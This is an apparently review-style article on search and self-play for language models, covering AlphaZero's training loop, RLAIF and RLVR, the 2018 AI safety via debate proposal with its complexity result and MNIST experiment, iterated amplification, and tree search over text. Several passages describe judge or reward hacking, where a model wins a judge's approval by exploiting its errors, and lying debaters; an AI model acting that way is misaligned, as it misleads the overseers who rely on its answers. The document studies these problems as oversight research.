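# Search and self-play for debate and open-ended question answering in language models

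## How game-playing programs learn, and what language lacks

Search and self-play are techniques from game-playing artificial intelligence. A program that searches tries out possible continuations before it moves and compares where they lead. A program that learns by self-play improves by playing against copies of itself. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, combined the two. It started from random play, had no human games to learn from, and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours.

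Researchers have since tried the same approach on language models, the programs behind chatbots. Some let a model search through many possible answers before it settles on one. Others set two models against each other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed one such game, debate, in which two models argue and a judge decides which of them wins. Unlike a finished game of Go, an essay on rent control can't be scored by fixed rules, so a person or another model has to judge whether it is right, and both make mistakes.

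### The AlphaZero loop

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, built AlphaZero from a neural network and a tree search. The network takes in a board position $s$ and puts out two things,

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The list $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for each possible move, and so amounts to a proposal about what to play. The number $v$ estimates the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Training begins with random parameters, when both outputs are worthless, and then goes round the following loop:

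1. From the current position the program runs a tree search of 800 simulated lines of play, which yields an improved list of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.
2. It draws a move from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, plays it, and searches again on behalf of the other side, until the game is over.
3. The rules of the game give the result $z$: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win.
4. The training procedure adjusts $\theta$ so that the proposal $\mathbf{p}$ comes closer to the search's $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the estimate $v$ closer to the actual result $z$. The adjusted network then plays the next games.

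In step 4 the procedure lowers the quantity

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

Here $(z-v)^2$ penalises wrong estimates of the result, $-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p}$ penalises giving little probability to the moves the search favoured, and the last term keeps the parameters from growing too large.

The search is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes it for AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero that played only Go. For every move in the tree, the program stores the network's probability $P$, the number of visits $N$, and the average value $Q$ of the positions that the move has led to. Each simulation starts at the current position and keeps taking the move with the highest $Q + U$, where $U$ is proportional to $P/(1+N)$. A move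 that the network rates as likely and that the search has rarely tried gets a large $U$. As visits accumulate, $U$ shrinks and the choice depends mostly on $Q$. The simulation stops when it reaches a position outside the tree. The network then evaluates that position, and the program includes the value in the average for every move on the path.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%, but the simulations through B keep reaching high-value positions, so B gets 600 of the 800 visits. The search then gives B a probability of 75%, and training moves the network's probability for B from 10% towards 75%. The next time a similar position comes up, the network favours B from the start, and the search can use more of its simulations on the moves that follow.

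Human skill does not limit this process, because the network never copies human players. It learns from its own search, which usually picks much stronger moves than the network does alone. Silver and colleagues measured the difference for the final AlphaGo Zero on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The network was rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with search. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 was rated 3,144. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted those moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player defeated it within the first 24 hours of its own training.

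A loop that learns from its own estimates could also amplify its own errors. In Go the rules prevent this. If $v$ is too optimistic about some kind of position, the program chooses such positions and loses, and those losses lower $v$. AlphaZero had perfect knowledge of the rules and used it to work out the position after each simulated move, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. Applying the rules takes very little computation, and AlphaZero played 21 million training games of Go in 34 hours. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and a network that has learned chess does not play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. Only the training procedure can be reused for a new subject, and it needs exact rules.

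### Plain language models and three ways to improve on them

A plain language model answers directly, with no search, opponent or judge. It first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a huge body of text. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Developers then fine-tune the model. They train it to reproduce good example answers, and then usually apply reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more probable. In the common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward reflects human preferences between answers.

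To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, appends it and repeats. This corresponds to AlphaZero choosing moves from its network's move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ without lookahead. Many newer models write a long chain of reasoning before the answer, in which they try approaches, check them and backtrack. This resembles search, but it happens within a single text and no separate scorer guides it.

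Best-of-N is the simplest search over answers. The model writes N answers to the same question, a scorer rates them, and the user gets the highest-rated one. This doesn't change the model's parameters. A good answer has to be among the N, and the scorer has to rate it highest. Results in *DeepSeek-R1* on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, illustrate both limits. A single attempt by the model DeepSeek-R1 was right 79.8% of the time. Among 64 attempts, at least one was right on 90.0% of the problems, which is what best-of-64 would reach with a perfect scorer. Majority voting, which takes the most frequent answer and needs no scorer, reached 86.7%. But voting works only when answers can match, as numbers can, and two essays almost never do.

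Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) changes the model itself. The model writes an answer, a second model acting as judge scores it or compares it with another answer, and the update makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Developers often replace the judge with a reward model trained on its past judgments. DeepSeek did this for helpfulness. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order because their position can sway a judge, and the company trained a reward model on 66,000 of the pairs. RLAIF needs no answer key, so it works for any question that a judge can read.

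Its weakness is judge hacking, where a model wins the judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. For example, if a judge overrates long and confident answers, training will reinforce length and confidence along with correctness, and length is easier to produce than correctness. In the last stage of its training, DeepSeek used preference rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that using them for more steps could lead to hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) offers a way to measure the effect. The judge stays fixed during training, and an answer checker that plays no part in the reward records whether the judge's verdicts are correct. The Matthews correlation coefficient between the verdicts and the truth is 1 when they agree perfectly and about 0 when the judge does no better than chance. The paper counts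 a fall in this coefficient as hacking.

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check against the known answer takes the judge's place. For a mathematics problem a program compares the final number with the solution; for code it runs tests. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained in this way, wrote 16 answers to each question. Leaving aside a second reward for correct formatting, each answer earned $r = 1$ if right and $r = 0$ if wrong, and the update depended on how it compared with its group:

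$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} .$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets $A = +1.73$ and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question. This is why *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field, describes rare positive signals as the main difficulty of RLVR. On AIME 2024, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

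Like AlphaZero, RLVR uses a reward that comes from a fixed rule, but it has no opponent or search tree, and it starts from a model already trained on text. DeepSeek's first attempts with much smaller models brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, so the method seems to depend on what the model has already learned from that text. The check is also less reliable than the rules of Go, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes how training then reinforces the accepted errors along with the correct answers.

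### Three differences between Go and language

Language offers far more possible moves than board games do. A Go player has at most 362 moves, placing a stone on one of 361 points or passing; Silver and colleagues encode 4,672 moves for chess and 11,259 for shogi. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. With a vocabulary of 50,000, about the size of that of GPT-2 (an early OpenAI model), ten tokens allow some $10^{47}$ sequences, against at most $4 \times 10^{25}$ for ten moves of Go, and ten tokens may not finish a sentence. The raw count overstates the difficulty, since nearly all of these sequences are gibberish to which the model gives almost no probability. Deciding what counts as a move is harder. If each token is a move, the search tree is thousands of levels deep. Longer passages make it shallower, but each position then has a practically unlimited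 number of continuations, and the search covers only the few that the model samples. *DeepSearch* (2025), a method for tree search over mathematical solutions, uses 256 tokens per move and at most about 64 moves.

Language also lacks a rule for deciding who won. In the notation of *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026), the reward for answer $y$ to question $x$ is $V(x,y)$, either 0 or 1, when a checker exists. For creative writing or a summary, the real target is a quality $Q(x,y)$ that no verifier can check. A judge can only approximate $Q$, and its errors do more harm as the search gets stronger. The highest-scoring of three candidate answers is probably just a good answer, but the highest-scoring of a million may well be one that the judge badly overrates. More search and training made AlphaZero better, but with a fallible judge they can make a language model worse. Irving and colleagues describe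 AlphaZero as a debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge, and most questions have no equivalent rules.

The remaining difference is that a half-finished argument is much harder to evaluate than a half-finished game. AlphaZero can stop a simulation after a few moves because $v$ gives a usable estimate of who is winning. The network learned to make that estimate from the results of millions of games, and MCTS averages over many positions, so errors in single evaluations tend to cancel out. In an argument, a proof with an early mistake may correct it later, and a fluent opening may lead nowhere. When a judge decides the outcome, estimating how an argument will end also means predicting the judge's verdict, so the estimate includes the judge's errors, and averaging does not remove them if they are all in the same direction.

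DeepSeek tried both step-by-step scoring and MCTS while developing R1, and gave up on both. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was correct, and that a model trained to score steps was open to reward hacking. In the MCTS experiments, limiting how far each position could branch kept the search manageable but could leave it stuck on mediocre solutions, and the value model was too difficult to train for the AlphaZero loop to work. Search with a ready-made value model could still improve answers at inference time, but DeepSeek could not get the model to improve repeatedly through its own search. The company adds that its failures do not prove the approach impossible.

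### Verifiable and open-ended questions

A question is verifiable if a program can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem that has a numerical result or a coding task that has tests. No program can check the answer to an open-ended question, such as whether a policy is wise, a summary is fair, or a story is good. Some questions fall between the two. DeepSeek found that a language model can reliably compare a short answer with a reference answer, but that this works less well for long texts, where correctness depends partly on taste.

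Much of the evidence on judges comes from verifiable questions, because experimenters can measure a judge's accuracy on them. They withhold the answer key, let the judge decide as if the question were open, and then check its decisions against the key. A truly open-ended question has no answer key, so a rise in the judge's approval may mean that the answers improved or that the model got better at hacking the judge. Results from mathematics or code may therefore not carry over to open-ended questions. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), who studied code and logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, warn against assuming that their findings hold in fuzzier domains.

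### Baselines for a fair comparison

Any of these methods should at least beat the plain language model answering directly. A method that does may have done so only by using more computation, since two debaters over several rounds write many times as much text as a single answer contains.

A fairer baseline is the same model using the same total compute, either to generate more samples or to reason for longer. Which of these works better depends on the model. On a set of competition problems from 2024, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens per problem, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens. Majority voting over 16 GPT-4o answers barely improved its result, although those answers used more tokens in total than DeepSeek-R1 did. These are two different models, so the gap is not due to thinking alone, but a method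 that beats only majority voting may still lose to a longer chain of reasoning.

A further baseline for debate is consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer before the judge without an opponent. A judge may do better after a debate simply from having read an argument. If consultancy helps the judge as much as debate does, the opponent has added nothing.

Debate as a training method has to beat RLAIF, where the judge scores answers without a debate, using the same judge, questions and number of training steps. Otherwise, any improvement could come from the reinforcement learning rather than the debate. On verifiable questions, RLVR can serve as a rough upper limit, since it shows how far the same model gets when the reward follows the answer key. The judge also needs a baseline, which is its accuracy when it sees the answer without any argument. Elasky and colleagues compared debate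 with such a judge and found that debate improved the reward labels only where the critic, the debater that looks for faults in the answer, was better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones.

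## The 2018 debate proposal and its tree-search experiment

Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, designed debate for questions whose answers people cannot judge without help. People can show a program how to label a photograph, and they can recognise a good backflip even if they can't do one. But an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for people to notice. A second model could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be wrong, in which case the first model should point that out, and so on. Debate turns this exchange into a game that continues until a judge can settle the dispute.

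### The game and its central claim

The game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each debater tries to make its own victory as probable as possible.

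The judge needs to be told how to pick a winner, for example by choosing the debater who "said the most useful true thing". Unlike in school debating, nobody assigns a debater a false answer to defend.

The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honesty is the best strategy, and self-play might find it. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold for some judges and questions but not others. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda from DeepMind, asked whether the claim holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than them at persuasion and deception.

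One example in the paper is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement may change the judge's opinion, so the debate continues until one debater sees no way to change it again and resigns. If Alice had switched to Hawaii on her second turn, she would have lost, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska, her original answer. In training, this rule rewards a debater for giving its best answer at the start.

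Go shows why debate might help a weak judge. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good, but can have a second copy of AlphaZero play the best countermove, have the first copy reply, and continue to the end of the game, when the score is easy to count. "AI safety via debate" therefore describes AlphaZero as a debate judged by the rules of Go. The comparison applies to language only where a person can judge the end of a debate roughly as reliably as a novice can count the score.

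### Why one line of argument can be enough

If a debater can choose from ten sensible statements at each turn, six turns allow a million debates. The full reason for an answer is the tree of all these points and counterpoints, but the judge reads only one path through it.

Suppose Alice's answer depends on a hundred supporting points, one of which is false. Alice can defend the 99 true ones, so Bob attacks the false one, and the judge has to examine only that point. Now suppose all hundred are true. Bob attacks the point that looks weakest to him, and Alice defends it successfully. The judge then has some reason to trust the other 99, since a strong opponent would have attacked any weaker one. Similarly, an amateur who watches two professionals play a game of Go can learn from the result which player is probably better, even without being able to assess the moves.

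All this depends on Bob playing well. Beth Barnes, a researcher at OpenAI who had run debates between people, said on Filan's podcast AXRP that a win is evidence for the winner's answer only if the opponent raised the relevant criticisms. Even a strong opponent can lose to a long argument that they know is wrong if they cannfind the false step in time. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

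The judge must also accept that one refuted point is enough to lose. Competitive debating penalizes speakers who leave an argument unanswered, but here a debater may ignore everything except the opponent's weakest point. This is a problem for conclusions that combine many pieces of weak evidence, some of which will be misleading even when the conclusion is right. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack only overconfidence. They add that this needs experiments, because people find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

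### The complexity result

Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length $n$. At $n = 60$, a procedure with $n^2$ steps takes 3,600 steps, while one with $2^n$ steps takes more than $10^{18}$, too many to be practical for most purposes.

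In the analogy, a polynomial-time program $H$ replaces the human judge. It outputs 1 for "true" and 0 for "false" and makes no mistakes. The debaters have unlimited computing power. What they can establish before this judge depends on the length of the debate.

With no debate, the judge answers the question $q$ alone by computing $H(q)$. The problems it can solve this way form the class P. If one model may make a single statement $x$, the judge only has to check a proposed solution. The answer is yes when some $x$ passes the check ($\exists x.\,H(q,x)$), and these problems form the class NP. A large sudoku is an example, because filling in the grid can take very long but checking a full grid is quick.

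With two statements, Alice proposes $x$ and Bob looks for an objection $y$. Alice can win if some $x$ survives every possible $y$:

$$\exists x\,\forall y.\; H(q,x,y) = 1 .$$

The holiday question has this form if the judge can compare any two destinations, since the best destination is the one that no alternative beats. Questions of this form make up the class $\Sigma_2\mathsf{P}$. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula and raises the debate one level in the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is one such problem.

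The paper proves that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which perfect play in a debate gives the right answer. The short proof uses the textbook result that every PSPACE problem can be written as a formula that alternates between "there is" and "for every" statements. The debate becomes a game in which Alice makes the choices for the "there is" statements and Bob makes them for the "for every" statements, so Alice can force a win exactly when the formula is true. Computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that PSPACE contains far harder problems than NP. A judge who can only check simple things might therefore be able to supervise much more through a debate than by inspecting answers directly.

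For example, suppose the question is how many primes there are from 0 to 15. The correct count is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven. She has to split her count between the two halves of the range. Bob names the half where her count is wrong, she splits that half, and they repeat this until only one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the halves | True counts | Half that Bob challenges |
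|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 0–7: 4; 8–15: 3 | 4; 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 8–11: 1; 12–15: 2 | 1; 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 12–13: 1; 14–15: 1 | 1; 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 14: 0; 15: 1 | 0; 0 | 15 |

Alice now has to maintain that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and she loses. She could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but her halves must add up to her false total, so one of them would always be wrong, and Bob could keep challenging the wrong half until one number was left. If she had said six and split her counts truthfully, he would have had no false half to challenge. The judge did four additions and one check. A debate over the number of primes below $2^{100}$ needs only 100 halvings, while the best known method of counting them takes roughly $2^{50}$ steps, or about $10^{15}$.

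Halving saves work only for the judge, because Alice must still know the counts and Bob must know which half is wrong. The same method settles a dispute about a long simulation if each step follows exactly from the one before. It fails if the simulation includes random noise, because Alice can choose noise that makes each step look plausible but the final result very improbable. Irving and colleagues do not expect real models to solve all of PSPACE, but they conclude from the theorem that the debaters' skill, rather than the judge's, could in principle limit what debate can solve.

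### The MNIST experiment

In 2018 language models were too weak to argue, so Irving and colleagues tested the debate game on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Both debaters see the whole image, but the judge sees only the pixels they reveal. The debaters' extra information stands in for an ability to reason better than the judge.

The judge is a small image-recognition network. Irving and colleagues trained one judge to name the digit from 6 randomly chosen non-black pixels and another to do so from 4. With random pixels, the two judges were right 59.4% and 48.2% of the time, compared with about 10% for blind guessing. The researchers then kept the judges fixed, because training them alongside the debaters would have required the correct labels, which aren't available in a real debate.

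In each game, one debater argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. They take turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time until the judge has seen 6 (or 4). The judge gives every digit a score, and in the main version the debater whose digit has the higher score wins. In one sample game, the image is a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which would fit a 6. The honest debater replies with pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none.

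The debaters learned nothing. They chose their moves by pure MCTS, which is AlphaZero's search without its network. For each move the program ran 10,000 rollouts. Each rollout went down the tree of possible pixel choices to a leaf, where the judge supplied the evaluation that a trained network supplies in AlphaZero. Irving and colleagues took the rule for choosing branches, PUCT, from AlphaGo Zero. For a pixel that the search has tried $N$ times, out of $T$ tries for all pixels in that position, the exploration term is

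$$U = \frac{c\,P\,\sqrt{T}}{1 + N} .$$

In AlphaGo Zero, $P$ comes from the network. Here every non-black pixel had the same $P$, 1 divided by the number of such pixels, and the constant $c$ was 1. Suppose a digit has 100 non-black pixels and the search has made 10,000 tries from a position. A pixel it has never tried has $U = 0.01 \times 100 / 1 = 1$, and a pixel it has tried 99 times has $U = 0.01 \times 100 / 100 = 0.01$. The paper's printed formula contains only $U$, without the average value $Q$ that AlphaGo Zero adds to it. After the last rollout, the program played the pixel it had tried most often.

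Irving and colleagues compared two rules for the liar. Under the stricter rule, the liar commits to a false digit before the first pixel. Under the looser rule, the liar wins if the judge's top choice among all ten digits is any wrong digit, so the liar can change its lie during the game. For the stricter rule, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded. With nine attempts, a liar may succeed through luck in the search, so they averaged three runs for each lie. Without the averaging, the honest debater's win rate was about one percentage point lower, at 87.7% with 6 pixels and 83.8% with 4.

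| Pixels | Judge alone, random pixels | First to move | Honest wins, no commitment | Honest wins, with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | honest | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | | liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | | mean | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | honest | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | | liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | | mean | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With commitment, debate raised accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with 6 pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with 4, even though a liar chose half of the pixels. Irving and colleagues explain that an image is more likely to contain convincing pixels for the truth than for a lie. Much of the gain came from commitment, since without it the honest debater's win rate was 14.5 points lower with 6 pixels and 25.5 points lower with 4. When the honest debater moved first with 4 pixels and the liar was free to adapt, the result was hardly better than with random pixels.

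The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A dishonest debater could easily pass off a 5 as an 8, for instance, or a 4 as a 9. The rules may be responsible, because they let debaters show only non-black pixels, so an honest debater could not disprove an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would have a white one.

The judge chose among ten digits when working alone but only between two in the committed game, which made the game easier for it, although giving the liar nine attempts made high accuracy harder to reach. The only baseline was random pixels. A consultancy baseline, in which one debater chooses all the pixels to support an assigned digit, would have separated the effect of having an opponent from the effect of seeing well-chosen evidence.

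The game also leaves out most of what makes debate in language difficult. It contains no language, and debaters can only reveal real pixels, so they cannot invent facts as they could with words. The debaters searched on the test images with full access to the judge, so the experiment approximates ideal play but does not show whether a model could learn to play that well. Irving and colleagues also decided in advance which debater would be honest. If honesty wins in such a setting, a debater free to choose should learn to be honest, but they did not train one to test this. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) reports that Kovařík used debate to train an image classifier that year.

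A second game, for human players, was a step closer to language. The judge has to decide whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The debaters may say anything, true or false, and each may reveal one pixel, which is guaranteed to be genuine. If Alice says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, Bob can call it a blade of grass, but then he has to explain why there is no green just above or below it. OpenAI staff played the game informally and found that the honest side tended to win, but they ran no formal experiment. In both games, the debaters' advantage is that they have information the judge lacks. Six years later, Irving told Quanta Magazine (*Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*) that the advantage may be of a different kind in tasks that require reasoning.

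### Training debaters with search or with reinforcement learning alone

Training debaters requires far more verdicts than people can give. Developers would therefore use human verdicts on a sample of debates to train a model that predicts them, and update it as the debates change. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving said any technique for zero-sum games could then train the debaters, and named Monte Carlo tree search, as in AlphaGo, and plain reinforcement learning as examples.

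Training with tree search would follow the AlphaZero loop. At each turn, the program tries several statements, simulates the replies and the rest of the debate, and scores the outcomes with the judge model. The debater then learns to produce the statement the search selected. With reinforcement learning alone, two copies of the model debate without looking ahead, and training then makes the winner's statements more likely and the loser's less likely.

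Search takes much more computation than reinforcement learning. At AlphaZero's 800 simulations per move, a debate of six statements takes 4,800 simulations, and each may involve writing several more statements. Reinforcement learning only requires writing the six statements in the debate. But search compares alternative statements at the same turn, while a single verdict on a whole debate doesn't show which statement decided it. Later training runs on mathematics used reinforcement learning.

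Self-play supplies opponents of matching strength. A beginner only has to beat another beginner, and the task becomes harder as both improve. Irving and colleagues also describe how self-play could go wrong. If both debaters learn to be honest, they may forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One of them could then return to lying and win for a while. Training against earlier versions of the model, as the first AlphaGo did, sometimes prevents such cycles but isn't guaranteed to. A reward that depends only on winning can also encourage gambles. A Go player who is behind may start a large fight because it offers some chance of a turnaround, and a losing debater may try a lie for the same reason.

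After training, a user can take the debater's opening answer. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Irving described another option that takes more compute, which is to run perhaps 1,000 debates from the same question and see which answer tends to win, as one might play out 1,000 games of Go to assess a move. He also described an unsolved problem with the method, which assumes that judging is easier than debating. If a model of the judge needs human-level ability before debate training can begin, developers must first solve for the judge the problem that debate was supposed to solve.

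### AlphaGo Zero and iterated amplification

Debate developed out of Christiano's earlier proposal, iterated amplification. Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced DeepMind's new Go program in *AlphaGo Zero* on 18 October 2017. A day later, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano compared the program with iterated amplification.

AlphaGo Zero's network learns from its own search, which gets stronger as the network improves. Amplification replaces the network with a question-answering model. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The combined answer should be better than the one the model would give alone, and the model learns to give it directly. Christiano was interested in doing without a reward function because it is hard to write one that faithfully reflects what people care about. *fig's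 shortform* corrects some details of his account. For example, AlphaGo Zero did not evaluate positions by playing games out to the end.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested amplification on five small algorithmic tasks. One task was to apply the same shuffle to 64 items $k$ times and say where a given item ends up. A question about eight shuffles, for example, reduces to two questions about four. A hand-written program stood in for the person who would split the questions. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Because the program always split the questions correctly, the experiment did not test whether people can do so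 for real problems.

The comparison with Go is weakest on feedback. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* observed that a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both players move at random, and that amplification has no such signal. AlexMennen (2018) points out in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* that people rate a Go program on a single scale, without distinguishing its capability from its alignment (whether it pursues the intended goal). A question-answering model can become more capable without becoming more honest. Debate, like Go, produces a winner in every game, but the winner depends on the judge.

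Debate and amplification both explore a tree too large for a person to see. Irving and colleagues match debate to a definition of PSPACE in terms of long games, and amplification to an equivalent definition in terms of deep recursion. The two methods differ in who chooses the path through the tree. To find the best of 1,024 holiday destinations by comparing pairs, amplification needs ten levels of questions. A debate needs two statements, because one debater names a destination and the opponent names a better one if there is one. Irving gave the Future of Life Institute an example with more at stake, in which people assess a job applicant and, without noticing, mark the person down for having a name that sounds black. Amplification corrects the error only if one of them thinks to ask whether the name influenced the decision, whereas in debate the opposing model can win by raising it.

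## Tree search and equilibrium search over a language model's answers

The MNIST debaters searched over pixels because the language models of 2018 were too weak to argue. By 2023 the models had improved enough for researchers to search over text. Some adapted AlphaZero's tree search, which builds an answer piece by piece and compares possible continuations. Others used equilibrium search, which starts from a list of finished answers and adjusts two sets of ratings until they agree.

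### Moves and values in text

AlphaZero's network outputs move probabilities and an estimate of the game's result. A language model already supplies the probabilities, but to run Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) on text, researchers have to decide how much text makes up one move and find a new source for the estimate.

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, treated each token as a move in one task, with trees up to 64 moves deep, and each sentence as a move in the others. When moves are sentences, the search considers only a few continuations sampled from the language model at each position. If a correct solution begins with a sentence that wasn't sampled, the search can't find it, however long it runs.

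The number of samples therefore matters a great deal. One of the tasks was the Game of 24, where the player must make 24 from four numbers using arithmetic. For 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. One version of MCTS solved 43.8% of the problems with at most 6 continuations per position, 71.3% with at most 20, and 80.7% with at most 50.

A move can also be larger than a sentence. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) describes systems in which every position in the tree is a complete solution and a move rewrites it. Larger moves keep the tree small, but the feedback is less precise because a single score covers the whole solution.

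For the estimate, the program can complete an unfinished answer several times and check how often it comes out right. It can also ask a language model to rate the unfinished answer, as two systems from 2023, Tree of Thoughts and RAP (Reasoning via Planning), did. Feng and colleagues trained a separate value model:

1. A fine-tuned language model writes many solutions to training problems.
2. A check against the known answer marks each finished solution right or wrong.
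3. The value model reads each solution step by step, and training moves its estimate after every step towards the final result.

Training lowers the squared error

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(v_\phi(s_{0:t}\mid x) - z_t\big)^2\Big],$$

where $x$ is the problem, $s_{0:t}$ the solution so far, and $z_t$ the target. The target is either the final result or a blend of that result with the model's own later estimates. Apart from the blending, this is AlphaZero's $(z-v)^2$ applied to text.

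Search worked better with the trained value model than with ratings from a prompted language model. Feng and colleagues ran the same simple search with Llama 2 7B generating the moves. On the Game of 24, the search solved 9.2% of the problems when Llama rated its own partial solutions, 21.0% when the stronger GPT-3.5 rated them, and 64.8% with the trained value model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the figures were 37.4%, 45.8% and 52.5%. Llama solved 41.4% of GSM8K without any search, so search guided by its own ratings lowered its accuracy. But the value model learned from problems with an answer key, which open-ended questions do not have.

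### Tree search against ordinary sampling

Tree search generates several times as much text as a single answer, so Feng and colleagues also compared it with ordinary sampling at a similar number of generated tokens. For ordinary sampling, they drew several complete solutions from the model and chose among the final answers by majority vote or by a vote weighted with a trained reward model's scores. The tree search in the table is the version closest to AlphaZero's. It scores unfinished solutions with the value model and chooses each move by the number of visits.

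| Task | Single answer | Tree search | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.4% (98 tokens) | 51.9% (561) | 46.8% (500) | 52.3% (500) |
| Game of 24 | 12.7% (76) | 63.3% (412) | 14.6% (684) | 50.6% (684) |
| PrOntoQA (logic puzzles) | 48.8% (92) | 99.4% (190) | 61.1% (273) | 83.2% (273) |

On GSM8K, tree search beat a single answer by 10.5 points, but the weighted vote did just as well with fewer tokens. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the tree containing at most six continuations per step, while ordinary sampling can use any sentence. Tree search was clearly ahead on the other two tasks. It also won 96.9% of a set of chess endgames, compared with 73.8% for the best of several ordinary attempts at a similar budget. The token counts somewhat favour tree search because they exclude the computation of the value model, which the search runs at many positions.

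In a fifth task, which had no right answers, GPT-2 small (125 million parameters) wrote responses to instructions token by token, and a reward function scored them. Tree search raised the average reward from 0.32 to 2.22, while the best of the ordinary samples reached 1.52 with about three times as many runs of the model. The search optimized the same reward used to evaluate it, so the result doesn't show that readers would prefer the text.

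### Training on what the search finds

Feng and colleagues also trained their models on the results of the search, as AlphaZero does. The program searched for solutions to the training problems, the language model learned to imitate the correct ones, and the value model learned from all of them. After one round, the language model solved 47.9% of GSM8K problems without search, up from 41.4%. With both models updated, accuracy with search rose from 51.9% to 56.5%.

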